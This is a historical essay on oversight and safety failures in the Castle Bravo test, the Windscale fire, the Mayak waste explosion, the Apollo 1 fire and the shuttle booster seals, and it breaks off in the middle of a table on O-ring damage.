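The worst American test accident happened in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory that the United States administered under a United Nations agreement. In November 1952 a joint task force of the commission and the armed services had exploded Mike, a hydrogen device of 10.4 megatons. It weighed 80,000 pounds and filled a three-storey building, so no aircraft could carry it. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller thermonuclear device that a bomber could carry. In *Castle Bravo*, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) describe the American response, an Emergency Capability Program ordered to produce a deliverable weapon as early as possible. They worked for Los Alamos, which designed the Bravo device, and for a Defense Department agency. They defend the task force but also reproduce much evidence against it.

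Before the Mike test, the task force evacuated the nearest inhabited atoll. Afterwards, its monitors could account for only about 5 per cent of the radioactive debris. Nobody had measured where the rest went, but most planners supposed that it had stayed in the stratosphere. For the next series, Operation Castle, the military services had less money, and the planners adopted a policy of making "every effort" to avoid evacuating islanders.

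They did add some safety margins. They assumed that dangerous fallout would come down for 12 hours instead of the usual 6, included smaller particles than before, and allowed for a wider contaminated area. When the task force's weather officer proposed relaxing the rule about wind direction, arguing that the debris would stay in the stratosphere, they refused because he had no proof.

The wind forecast got worse on the night before the test. According to *The Bravo Accident*, the task force downgraded the outlook to unfavourable and ordered its ships 50 miles further out. The forecasters assumed the worst case for the light winds around 10,000 feet, which was that they would push debris towards Rongelap and Rongerik, atolls more than 100 miles to the east. They calculated that the debris would take 12 to 15 hours to get there and concluded that none should arrive. General Percy Clarkson,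 the task force's commander, and his scientific director, Alvin Graves, went ahead. They had been ready by 27 February, when the weather was slightly better, but their orders forbade a first shot before 1 March. Graves later wrote that he would rather "fire when the weather is suitable" than schedule a date.

Bravo exploded at 6.45 in the morning on 1 March 1954. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives the predicted yield as 5 to 6 megatons and the actual yield as 15. The fuel was lithium deuteride, in which 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6 and the rest mostly lithium-7. A neutron that strikes lithium-6 produces helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The prediction had left out the equivalent reaction in lithium-7. As Warrior Maven's *Those Who Witnessed Castle Bravo Looked into Armageddon* explains, neutrons turned the lithium-7 into tritium and helium as well:

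⁷Li + n → ³H + ⁴He + n

The extra tritium fed more fusion, which released more fast neutrons.

Brookings says the result shocked the scientists, but they had not ruled it out. On 18 February Los Alamos had sent the task force an upper limit of about 15 megatons for the yield. The laboratory did not expect a yield that high but wanted safety planning to allow for it. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, assumed an even larger yield when he decided how far away to keep the aircraft. Kunkle and Ristvet think his caution may have saved the aircrews.

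They also argue that the islands would have received fallout even at the predicted yield, and their figures for Rongelap give this some support. Koon, a later Castle shot fired on an island, had less than a hundredth of Bravo's yield but would have given someone living on Rongelap a dose of about 6 roentgens (roughly 6 rem for this kind of radiation). Yankee, a 13.5-megaton shot fired from a barge in the lagoon, would have given less than 2 roentgens. The comparison is rough because winds differed from shot to shot, but a bomb exploded on land throws up heavy particles of coral that soon fall back. The task force had developed barges partly to reduce fallout, but it put Bravo on the reef because the scientists' instruments needed fixed pipes more than half a mile long.

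The main error was about the shape of the cloud. The planners had assumed a column of debris 15 miles wide, reaching the base of the stratosphere at about 60,000 feet. Particles fall at roughly 5,000 feet an hour, so anything from higher up would take at least 12 hours to land and would lose much of its radioactivity on the way. But the top of the cloud was 75 miles wide within ten minutes, and large grains fell from it quickly. White powder was settling on Rongelap before noon. The planners had added safety margins to three numbers in their model, but the model was wrong about where the fallout would come from.

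An Air Force officer later claimed that scaling up the results of a small Nevada test would have revealed the danger. Kunkle and Ristvet answer convincingly that a Navy laboratory had done this months earlier, and that its map showed the inhabited atolls out of danger. Harold Plank's warning is harder to dismiss. He had directed the sampling aircraft at the Mike test, and in July 1953 he reported possible fallout from the top of its cloud. The planners treated the matter as having no practical importance.

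### The missed alarm and the public account

Twenty-eight American servicemen ran a weather station on Rongerik. They had an automatic radiation meter but no training in radiation safety, and one of them called the meter "one screwy recorder". At 2.50 pm the reading went off the top of the scale, and a message reached the command ship about an hour later. Officers there doubted the reading because an aircraft that should have been near Rongerik had reported clean air. They did not know that it had changed its route. Shortly after midnight, the servicemen were ordered to stay inside metal buildings. Rongelap was evacuated on 3 March.

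A person who stayed on Rongelap would have received about 180 roentgens from Bravo, more than 45 times the task force's limit for its own members. *The Bravo Accident* counts 239 exposed Marshallese. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed islanders, probably because they include Ailuk, an atoll the task force did not evacuate.

Fallout from Bravo also landed on the 23 crew of the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat outside the official Danger Area. The area's name was misleading because its boundary had little to do with radiation. The United States had drawn it mainly to keep foreign observers from learning the bombs' yields. Before each test, the planners searched for ships in the zone where they expected fallout, which changed with the wind.

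In May the islanders petitioned for an end to the tests, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, but the United States continued testing there until 1958. One of the fishermen died. Another of the Archive's pages reports a National Cancer Institute estimate that fallout might account for up to 55 per cent of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and neighbouring Ailinginae. Rongelap's people returned in 1957 but left again in 1985 because the atoll was still contaminated.

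Strauss told the press on 31 March 1954 that the wind had "failed to follow the predictions" and carried the fallout south. Nine days later, the task force cabled the commission's headquarters that the forecast had been nearly right, and its weather officers complained that Strauss had made them look bad. He may have been relying on early, mistaken reports of a narrow strip of fallout. But he blamed the weather for what had been a mistake about the cloud, and *The Bravo Accident* still repeats his explanation.

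The full radiological record was harder for the islanders to get. The task force classified its 743-page safety report as Secret Restricted Data, as it did all its reports. In May 1979 Tony de Brum, a Marshallese senator who as a boy had watched a survey party land on his atoll, asked the US government for the survey's results. Officials replied that the available data contained none. Kunkle and Ristvet found the results in the safety report and blame poor scholarship rather than secrecy. But the government did not declassify the relevant parts until June 1979, the month after his request.

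### The dispute with Gofman and Tamplin

After Bravo, scientists argued about how much harm smaller doses did to much larger numbers of people. By the late 1960s the government's Federal Radiation Council allowed the general population an average of 0.17 rad a year from nuclear activities, on top of natural and medical radiation. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin worked at the commission's Livermore laboratory, where Gofman had founded the biomedical division. In an October 1969 paper, summarised in Garrison-Morton's *Low dose radiation and cancer*, they argued for cutting the limit at least tenfold, to below 0.017 rad.

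Their argument depended on whether any dose is safe. If harm rises in proportion to dose, with no safe threshold, the expected number of extra cancers is the average dose times the population times the risk per rad. For 200 million Americans at 0.17 rad each, the total dose is 34 million person-rads, so even a risk of one cancer per 10,000 person-rads would mean 3,400 extra cases from each year's exposure. (That risk is an illustration, not their estimate.) They presented this argument to a Senate subcommittee in November. In *Studies of Radium-Exposed Humans*, a supplement to their testimony, Gofman and Tamplin (1969) also attacked one of the main sources of evidence for the existing limit.

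The commission's rebuttal, *Response to Gofman and Tamplin* (1970), rejected the claim that the standards were inadequate. Nuclear activities, mostly weapons tests, had used less than a tenth of the permitted dose, so the cancers Gofman and Tamplin predicted were a forecast of what a large reactor industry might cause if it used the whole allowance. This was a fair point about current exposure but a weak reason to keep the allowance. Jesse Steinfeld, the Surgeon General, asked for a re-evaluation of the standards and enclosed a letter to Senator Edmund Muskie that described the two men's approach as similar in principle to that of the expert bodies that set the limits.

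Gofman said that the commission punished them. The contents of his oral history, which the university consortium ORAU hosts online, include ostracism and sanctions for his public dissent. In 1970 the Joint Committee asked for an investigation. The minutes of the commission's Advisory Committee for Biology and Medicine record that two investigators visited the laboratory and found no evidence of reprisal. One of them was the commission's assistant general manager, so the commission was investigating itself. The finding may have been correct, but an outsider had little reason to accept the commission's word over Gofman's.

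### The reforms of 1974 and 1977

By then critics of nuclear power were saying openly that an agency could not both promote reactors and judge their safety. In the autumn of 1974 President Ford signed a law that abolished the commission and divided its work. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed and inspected civilian reactors, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and weapons production. This separated the regulation of civilian reactors from their promotion, but the reform did much less for the weapons plants. They stayed outside the new regulator's control, and the agency that ran them still largely oversaw their safety. Their contamination later became one of the government's largest clean-up liabilities.

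The Joint Committee outlasted the Commission by three years. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called it a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and the US Congress (1977) abolished it in a law approved on 20 September 1977. Under the US Code's *42 USC 2258*, its functions passed to whichever House and Senate committees covered each subject. This ended the committee's monopoly on atomic information within Congress and let members with other priorities, such as the environment, examine the programme. It also broke up a specialist staff and left no single committee responsible for the whole field.

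In 2004 the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 called congressional oversight of intelligence dysfunctional. According to the Congressional Research Service, it offered the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as a model for repairing it. Congress did not adopt the idea, and it could not have fully restored the committee's old concentration of power, because the Supreme Court had ruled the legislative veto unconstitutional in 1983.

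## The Windscale and Mayak accidents of 1957

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also cut off Britain, whose scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project. In January 1947 a small committee of British ministers agreed to build a bomb without American help. William Penney, who led the work, thought a country could no longer count as a first-class power unless it had made one. By then the Soviet Union was building its own plutonium works, Mayak, in the southern Urals. In 1957 both programmes had serious accidents within two weeks of each other. On 29 September a waste tank exploded at Mayak, and on 10 October workers at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, found a reactor on fire. The Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007) counts the two among the first major nuclear accidents to spread radioactivity beyond the plant.

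### Air-cooled piles and the demand for tritium

Windscale had two reactors, known as piles, which turned uranium into plutonium for bombs. The core of each was a large block of graphite, a form of carbon that slows neutrons, with horizontal channels drilled through it. Workers pushed fuel cartridges into the front of the channels, pushing the oldest ones out of the back into a trough of water. Each cartridge was a uranium rod sealed in an aluminium can with fins that shed heat. The can kept air away from the uranium, which could catch fire when hot.

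The Americans cooled their plutonium reactors with water. British engineers decided against this partly to save time, because the only suitable site, beside a loch in the Scottish Highlands, needed a water purification plant that might have delayed the project by two years. They also feared that a pile that lost its water would run out of control in seconds. They instead used fans to blow air through the channels and up a chimney 120 metres high. Air cooling removed the danger of losing water, but it sent air straight from the core into the sky. If a can of fuel split and caught fire, the same air would feed the fire.

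The graphite also caused difficulty. Fast neutrons knock carbon atoms out of their places in the crystal, and the displaced atoms store energy, called Wigner energy after the physicist Eugene Wigner. If enough of it builds up, it can escape suddenly as heat. The Americans had warned of this, but the British had little experience of it until the temperature of Pile 2 rose without explanation. The operators then began deliberately heating the graphite to above about 250 °C, which lets the atoms slip back into place and release their energy gradually. They did this eight times on Pile 1 before October 1957, and each time it was harder to release all the energy.

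The piles also had to produce tritium for a hydrogen bomb. Winston Churchill's government had committed Britain to building the bomb, and the schedule tightened when the United States and the Soviet Union began discussing limits on testing that might take effect in 1958. A country without a working bomb by then might never be able to test one. There was no time to build a new reactor for tritium, so the plant's managers loaded Pile 1 with enriched uranium and with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, two metals that burn readily.

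The designers then asked for about five times as much tritium. To produce it, the managers trimmed the cooling fins on the fuel cans and used thinner cans that held more material. Trimming the fins raised output but made the fuel run hotter. Technical staff warned against the new cartridges and the changes to the cans, but their superiors overruled them.

The first production run went well, and the managers concluded that the extra heat did not matter. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, writing later about the space shuttle, called this kind of reasoning the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault because earlier uses did not end in disaster. But the run had not tested the instruments. The thermocouples that measured the core's temperature were where the core would have been hottest under the original design. The new loading moved the hot spots, so the operators could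 see normal readings while another part of the pile overheated.

### Cockcroft's filters

Despite the hurry, the project did include one safety margin, the filters on the chimneys. While the piles were under construction, the physicist Terence Price worked out that a cartridge might miss the water trough and break on the floor behind it, and that the fans would then carry burning uranium dust up the chimney. He raised this at a meeting and suggested filters. The others thought filters would be too difficult, and nobody put his suggestion in the minutes. John Cockcroft, who directed the atomic research establishment at Harwell, took it seriously and ordered the filters. Builders had already started on the chimneys, so they had to hoist the filters to the top, which was very expensive and caused some delay. People on the project called the filters Cockcroft's Folly.

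Price was right about the cartridges. So many missed the trough that staff routinely walked through the ducts with shovels to scoop them back into the water. During the fire the filters caught most of the radioactive dust, about 95 per cent by the usual account and roughly 90 per cent according to Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl*. They caught much less of the iodine, which can escape as a vapour.

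The chimney filters survived as a safety margin, while the margin in the fuel cans did not, for two reasons. Cockcroft had the rank to impose the filters, which Price did not. Removing some of the filters also would not have yielded more tritium, whereas the fins on the fuel cans hindered production every day.

### The fire and the Penney inquiry

On 7 October 1957 the operators began the ninth release of Wigner energy. Temperatures started to fall across the core, except in one channel, where they kept rising. The operators took this to mean that most of the graphite had not released its energy. The next morning they heated the pile again. Temperatures rose throughout the core, and the release seemed to have worked.

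Early on 10 October, when the pile should have been cooling, the temperature at one thermocouple was still rising, and it reached 400 °C. The operators turned up the fans. A cartridge was burning, and the extra air spread the fire to the channels around it. When detectors in the chimney then showed radioactivity, the operators attributed it to a burst cartridge, a familiar fault. A remote scanner had jammed, so two men in protective clothing pulled out an inspection plug and saw red-hot fuel. The pile had probably been on fire for almost two days.

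Tom Tuohy, one of the plant's managers, climbed repeatedly to the top of the reactor to look down at the flames at the back. His men pushed out undamaged cartridges to make a firebreak and tried to ram out the burning ones with scaffolding poles, but the cartridges had jammed. Carbon dioxide had no effect. By 1:30 a.m. on 11 October, about 11 tonnes of uranium were burning, and the heat threatened the concrete around the core. Tuohy decided to use water, knowing that hot metal can split water and release hydrogen, which might explode. Hoses alone did not put out the fire, but the flames died down after he sent everyone except the fire chief out of the building and shut off the air. Water ran through the reactor for another day.

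The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which owned Windscale, set up an inquiry under Penney. It sat in private from 17 to 25 October and reported on the 26th. It found that the main cause was the second heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too fast. It praised their handling of the fire but was very critical of the plant's technical and organisational failings. The inquiry was quick and competent, but it was not independent oversight, because Penney had led the bomb programme whose demands had led to changes in the pile, and he reported to the Authority that ran it.

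Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, refused to publish the report. He feared it would damage public confidence in nuclear power, and he was trying to persuade the United States to resume nuclear cooperation, which Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy would have to consider. Macmillan's grandson later suggested that Congress might have blocked the deal if it had known what British ministers had allowed at Windscale, though nobody can test this. On 8 November the government gave Parliament a White Paper based on Penney's findings. The White Paper attributed the fire to an error of judgement by the people who had then risked their lives to put it out. The two countries signed their agreement the following July.

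The full report became public in January 1988, and the *Journal of Radiological Protection* reprinted it as *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* (2017). Some information had been kept secret even from the plant's own staff. Before the fire, the scientist Frank Leslie had found radioactivity around the site and in the nearby village, but his findings were not passed on.

### The milk ban and the missing cancers

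The authorities evacuated nobody around Windscale, but they acted quickly to restrict milk. Iodine-131 from contaminated grass concentrates in cows' milk, then in the small thyroid glands of children who drink it. The isotope loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so keeping the milk off the market for a few weeks removes most of the danger. Scientists set a limit for milk that was intended to keep a child's thyroid dose below 200 milligrays (20 rads), and officials banned local milk that exceeded it. The ban covered about 500 square kilometres and lasted some six weeks in the worst area, and around three million litres of milk were poured away.

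Measurements on 29 local children typically gave thyroid doses of a few tens of milligrays. The highest was 160 milligrays, which suggests that some children still drank contaminated milk.

Older accounts put the release of iodine-131 at 740 terabecquerels (a terabecquerel is a trillion radioactive decays a second). *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) uses a later estimate of 1,800. The fire also released polonium-210, which is dangerous if inhaled. Official estimates of the harm left it out until 1983, when the estimate was 33 deaths from cancer. In 1988 a government report raised this to about 100 deaths and 90 non-fatal cancers over 40 to 50 years.

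These figures come from the same kind of multiplication that Gofman and Tamplin used against the Atomic Energy Commission. Clarke, an earlier researcher, tentatively expected about 60 thyroid cancers from a total dose across Europe of about 26,000 person-grays, or one case for every 430 person-grays. People in Cumbria within 50 kilometres of the plant received about 3,200 person-grays, which at that rate gives seven or eight cases.

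To look for the thyroid cancers Clarke had predicted, McNally and colleagues traced children born in Cumbria between 1950 and 1958 through the British cancer registries for 1981 to 2020. Among the 4,709 born in the more contaminated areas, five developed thyroid cancer, compared with about seven expected at the rate in the rest of the county. The rate ratio was 0.68, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 1.56, so a doubling of the risk is unlikely but a small increase is possible. Some of Clarke's predicted cases would have been in people too old for the study. The researchers found no sign of an excess. They think that the milk ban worked and that multiplying many small doses by a standard risk factor probably gives unreliable forecasts.

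Their result applies to the thyroid and leaves open the larger estimate of 100 deaths. No study is likely to settle that estimate, because 100 deaths spread across a whole country over half a century would be too few to detect among ordinary cancers. A separate study of workers who fought the fire and cleaned up afterwards found no significant long-term effect on their health.

### Waste in the Techa River

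The harm at Mayak began well before the explosion. Between 1945 and 1948, Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's security chief, directed the plant's hasty construction to end the American nuclear monopoly. A report for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency describes substandard buildings and prisoners who did much of the work, including highly technical procedures. According to *Mortality of populations potentially exposed to ionising radiation, 1953–2010*, the average worker received around 200 milligrays or more a year until 1953, about 40 times the highest annual average of recent decades. Some workers accumulated 10 grays over their careers. Workers had no respirators against plutonium dust until 1958.

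From 1949 to 1956 the plant discharged an estimated 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste into the Techa, a small river that people downstream used for water. *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents* reports that 23,500 people lived in 41 villages along the river in 1950. Doctors who examined 587 residents in 1953 reportedly found radiation sickness in 200 of them. The government eventually moved several thousand people out of about 20 villages.

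The dumping helped produce plutonium sooner but left harm for later. Discharges from Windscale's chimneys and pipes did the same on a much smaller scale. McNally and colleagues cite an estimate that a child in Seascale, the nearest village, received about the same thyroid dose from 25 years of routine discharges as from the fire.

### The explosion of tank 14

Mayak stored its most radioactive liquid in metal tanks inside concrete vaults. Each tank held 70 to 80 tonnes of waste, mainly nitrate salts. Radioactive decay kept heating the waste, so water had to carry the heat away, and instruments measured the temperature and the level of the liquid. In September 1957 the temperature control on tank 14 failed and too little cooling water reached it. The liquid boiled off, and the dry salts heated to about 350 °C and exploded at 4.20 in the afternoon of 29 September.

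The tank held about 740 petabecquerels of radioactivity (a petabecquerel is a thousand terabecquerels). About 90 per cent of it fell within five kilometres as coarse debris. The wind carried the remaining 74 petabecquerels north-east over a strip 300 kilometres long, where about 270,000 people lived in 217 towns and villages. Comparing this total with Windscale's iodine would be misleading because the Mayak mixture contained strontium-90, which lasts for decades and collects in bone. A few weeks without milk would therefore not have been enough to protect people.

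Plant staff measured radiation along the path of the cloud that same night. The evacuations went much more slowly:

| Time after the explosion | People moved |
|---|---|
| 7 to 14 days | 1,100 from the three nearest villages |
| 250 days | 2,280 from seven villages |
| 330 to 670 days | 8,300 from twelve villages |

The three nearest villages received the highest doses despite the early evacuation. *Electron paramagnetic resonance measurements of absorbed dose in teeth* estimates doses from external radiation at 650 to 1,300 milligrays there, compared with 50 to 270 in the places where people waited up to 250 days to be evacuated.

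Food control was weaker still. Before the accident the two affected provinces had only one laboratory that could measure radioactivity in food, inside Mayak. The government did not set provisional limits until May 1958. In the first two years inspectors removed only 2 or 3 per cent of the local food and fodder. Police guarded a closed zone, but villagers kept grazing animals and cutting hay in parts of it because they had little clean pasture and no official had told them about the contamination.

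The death toll is uncertain. A common figure is at least 200 from radiation sickness, but the Defense Threat Reduction Agency report says there were no immediate casualties. The evidence for later cancers is better. Russian researchers followed about 21,400 people from the contaminated strip and found that the risk of solid cancers rose with dose. Their average dose to the stomach was only 28 milligrays, similar to the thyroid doses of many Cumbrian children. But an effect was easier to detect than in McNally's study because the group was more than four times as large and some doses reached 600 milligrays.

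### Medvedev and the silence of the West

The Soviet government said nothing in public. Doctors and ecologists studied the region from 1957 onwards and reached their first general conclusions in 1975, but could not publish them openly until 1990. The secrecy extended beyond the nuclear industry, and the government later concealed the cause of an anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk.

Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London, mentioned the Mayak disaster in a magazine article in 1976. When Western experts doubted him, he collected evidence from papers in which Soviet scientists had been able to publish measurements of radioactivity in fish, plants and soil, but not its cause. His book appeared in 1979, but several American nuclear scientists remained unconvinced. One analysis, quoted in *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), instead attributed the evidence to "a series of relatively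 minor incidents, embellished by rumor". Soviet records released later showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth, although Russian specialists complain that the first foreign accounts contained many errors.

The CIA had known of an accident since 1959, according to the anti-nuclear writer Anna Gyorgy, who obtained some of its files under the Freedom of Information Act. She inferred that the agency kept quiet to protect the young American nuclear industry from public alarm. Ordinary caution would explain the silence equally well, since intelligence agencies rarely publish what they know about a rival's weapons plants for fear of exposing their sources. Whatever the reason, the silence spared Soviet officials embarrassment and American officials questions about their own tanks of similar waste at Hanford, the plutonium plant in Washington State.

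### How soon others could learn

Britain and the Soviet Union had the same conflict of interest as the US Atomic Energy Commission, because the people who wanted the plutonium also set the safety rules. Democracy did not by itself protect the safety margin at Windscale, where British managers overruled their technical staff to meet a testing deadline. Mayak had delivered its first bomb by 1949, but in 1957 it was still using buildings and working habits from the rush. Neither plant had an independent regulator with the power to stop it, and at both, heat built up because measurement or control failed.

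Secrecy made more difference after the accidents. British officials could ban milk within days because they were prepared to admit why. Soviet officials could not tell farmers which fields to avoid without revealing the accident. Greater contamination and a lack of laboratories would have made their task harder in any case, but secrecy added to the difficulty. Within a month of the fire, reactor engineers anywhere could read in the White Paper that heating graphite to release its stored energy might set fire to the fuel. The government closed Pile 2, and nobody has built an air-cooled reactor since. Engineers responsible for waste tanks in other countries had no comparable account of Mayak for more than 30 years.

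British openness had limits, though. The Penney report stayed classified until 1988, only about a year before the Soviet Union admitted the Mayak explosion in 1989, according to IOP Publishing's *journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) describes how Cold War tensions hindered scientific exchange until the political changes of the early 1990s.

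Publishing the case for a quick milk ban did not ensure that anyone would act on it. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, it released about a thousand times as much iodine-131 as Windscale had. By then the case for a ban had been in the open literature for nearly three decades, and Soviet specialists had their own secret experience of contaminated food. The authorities still failed to keep contaminated milk from children in the worst-affected areas, and thousands of those children later developed thyroid cancer.

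## Apollo and the Space Shuttle, 1961 to 2003

NASA, the civilian space agency that the United States set up in 1958, worked largely in public. It published its budgets, and television cameras covered its launches. Yet 17 astronauts died in three accidents, in 1967, 1986 and 2003, and each time NASA had evidence of the hazard beforehand. This suggests that secrecy was not the main reason that Windscale and Mayak lost their safety margins.

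### The missile gap and Kennedy's deadline

Apollo began when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in rockets of every kind. After the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence estimated that they might have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians called the expected Soviet lead the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. President Eisenhower doubted that it existed, partly because photographs from U-2 spy planes showed no large deployment, but he would not publish evidence from secret flights. By September 1961 satellite photographs had helped bring the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

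The Soviet Union took a real lead in human spaceflight when Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth on 12 April 1961. Later that month Kennedy asked whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon and back. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* explains that NASA could quickly say yes because it had been studying a landing since 1959. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a landing before the end of the decade. He had no known Soviet date to beat, and Soviet leaders did not approve a landing programme until August 1964.

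### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967 Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were rehearsing a launch in an Apollo capsule on top of an unfuelled rocket. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the cabin held pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch (psi), slightly above the outside air pressure. In space it would have held oxygen at only 5 psi. Air at sea level contains about 3 psi of oxygen, so the cabin had more than five times the normal amount, and materials that burn slowly in air burn fiercely in that much oxygen. The cabin contained a lot of such material, some of it there only for the test.

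An electrical arc near the floor was the most probable cause of the fire. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. Even without a fire, it took at least 90 seconds to remove. The cabin burst about 15 seconds after the crew reported the fire. All three men soon lost consciousness from toxic gases and died before rescuers opened the hatch, almost five minutes after the crew's report.

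NASA had left out a quick-opening hatch because it might open by accident in space, and a fire extinguisher because it might fill the cabin with toxic fumes. The designers thought they could do without both because they had tried to remove every source of ignition. The crew's safety therefore depended on preventing every spark. Nobody had classed the test as hazardous, so no emergency team was standing by. The first firemen arrived after about nine minutes and the first doctor after about twelve.

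NASA had commissioned research on fires in oxygen-rich cabins, published in 1964. The only explanation the committee could find for the oversight was that the earlier Mercury and Gemini capsules had used pure oxygen without a fire. Windscale's managers had reasoned the same way after their first successful production run.

### The Phillips review

During the investigation, senators learned that NASA had known for more than a year of serious trouble at North American Aviation, the company that built the capsule. Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed Apollo, had led a review of the company in late 1965. According to the copy of the review NASA has published, the reason was the company's "continual failure" to make the progress the programme needed. Time's *Space Blind Spot* reports Phillips's testimony that NASA had considered taking part of the work away from the company.

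The committee learned of the review when Jules Bergman, an ABC News reporter, telephoned its staff director off the record, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. When Senator Walter Mondale asked about it at a hearing on 27 February 1967, NASA officials said they knew of no such report. NASA acknowledges in a note attached to the documents that its head, James Webb, had apparently never heard of it. But George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight and testified at the same hearing, had sent the company his own letter with Phillips's findings. The committee eventually got the report from an unofficial source, and Time's *Space* describes Webb repeatedly refusing to discuss it in open session.

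Mondale complained that NASA had a habit of "swamping Congress with engineering details" while telling it too little about policy and management. NASA's budgets and hearings were public, but the senators could not ask for this document because they had not known it existed. Two of them, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, suggested requiring NASA to report, without being asked, any major contract heading for a cost overrun of 15 per cent, any repeated missed deadlines, and any problem serious enough to need a special review like Phillips's.

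NASA's witnesses denied that the problems Phillips found had led to the fire. Brooke and Percy noted that the capsule had been on the production line during his review, and that some of his conclusions resembled those of the accident investigators, who criticised the capsule's wiring and workmanship. An earlier report to Congress might have improved the workmanship, but it would probably not have led anyone to question the oxygen, whose danger hundreds of engineers and the astronauts had missed.

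### Redesign and delay

Six of the eight members of the board that investigated the Apollo 1 fire worked for NASA. According to the NASA history *Chariots for Apollo*, many journalists expected that the full story would never come out. But the board sharply criticised NASA's management, and Congress had the board's report ten weeks after the fire.

NASA severely restricted flammable material in the cabin, which the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences considered the most important change. NASA also fitted a quick-opening hatch, provided a way to put out fires and eventually filled the cabin on the launch pad with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. It set up a flight safety office independent of the programme offices, and Congress created an outside panel to advise on hazards.

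These changes delayed the first crewed flight from February 1967 to October 1968. The committee called the target of a landing by the end of 1969 essential to good management and said missing it would be regrettable, but it found no fault with the delay. Brooke and Percy went further and wrote that a later landing would be no disaster. By May 1967 NASA's estimate of Apollo's total cost had risen by $472 million, about 2 per cent, mostly because of the slower launch schedule. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on the Moon on 20 July 1969, five months before the target date.

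### Public accounts and incomplete records

Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, calculated Apollo's cost from NASA's annual budget requests to Congress, which also listed what the agency had actually committed two years earlier. He arrived at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973 (about $309 billion in 2025 dollars), or $28 billion with the Gemini flights and the robotic Moon probes included. NASA had told Congress in 1973 that Apollo cost $25.4 billion, within 2 per cent of his figure for Apollo alone.

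Members of Congress could therefore follow the spending as it happened, whereas most of those who voted to fund the Manhattan Project's factories did not know what the money was for. The records were still incomplete and inconsistent. NASA's 1973 statement gave no yearly figures, and many detailed accounts have since disappeared. The often-quoted total of about $20 billion leaves out ground facilities, salaries and overheads. Dreier found notes from an undated meeting of NASA's cost estimators that refer to discrepancies of 15 to 20 per cent.

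### The R-16 explosion

The Soviet rocket programme had its worst accident on 24 October 1960, and the public learned almost nothing about it. Crews at the launch site now called Baikonur were preparing the R-16, a new intercontinental missile, for its first flight. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the missile forces, wanted it to fly before the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution on 7 November. When the missile developed leaks and electrical faults, technicians repaired it fully fuelled, with Nedelin sitting nearby, instead of taking the safe course of draining its toxic fuel and starting again. A wrongly set control started the second-stage engine, which burned through the tanks below it. More than 70 people died, and some estimates exceed 100.

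The Soviet government announced that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and did not admit the explosion until 1989. A secret inquiry led to stricter rules on the launch pad, but the secrecy made it harder for other countries to learn from the accident. In March 1961 Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, died after a fire in an oxygen-rich test chamber, and the government kept the accident secret until 1986. American engineers might have learned from it before Apollo 1, although they had already failed to act on their own research.

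### How the shuttle's seals were meant to work

The space shuttle first flew in 1981 and used two solid-fuel boosters, which Morton Thiokol built under the direction of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each was a steel tube made of stacked segments. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident explains that at each joint a tongue on one segment fitted into a slot in the next, with two rubber O-rings between them and a layer of putty to shield the rings from hot gas. At ignition, the gas would press on the putty, the putty would compress the air behind it, and the air would push the first ring into the gap and seal it, with the second ring as a backup.

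In a 1977 test, pressure bent the metal parts apart, although the designers had expected it to close them up. The gap widened just as the rings had to fill it, and the second ring could lose contact with the metal. Engineers at Marshall called the design unacceptable, but Thiokol's engineers did not think the movement would cause serious problems.

Cold weakened the seal because cold rubber springs back slowly. When Thiokol tested this in 1985, a ring at 100°F (38°C) stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F (24°C) it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F (10°C) it had not regained contact after ten minutes. Thiokol's engineers relied on the second ring only for the first 0.17 seconds after ignition.

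### Accepting damage one flight at a time

Nobody had designed the rings to touch hot gas. The table shows how NASA and Thiokol responded as evidence of damage accumulated:

| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas erodes a first ring by 0.053 inches | Marshall does not report it at the next top-level flight review |
| December 1982 | Marshall's managers accept that the second ring is not a reliable backup | NASA waives its rule requiring one |
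| February 1984 | Rings erode again | Marshall records that the problem need not delay launches |
| January 1985 | Gas gets past first rings on the coldest flight so far, at 53°F (12°C) | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A first ring fails completely and the second one erodes | Marshall imposes a launch constraint, then waives it for every later flight |

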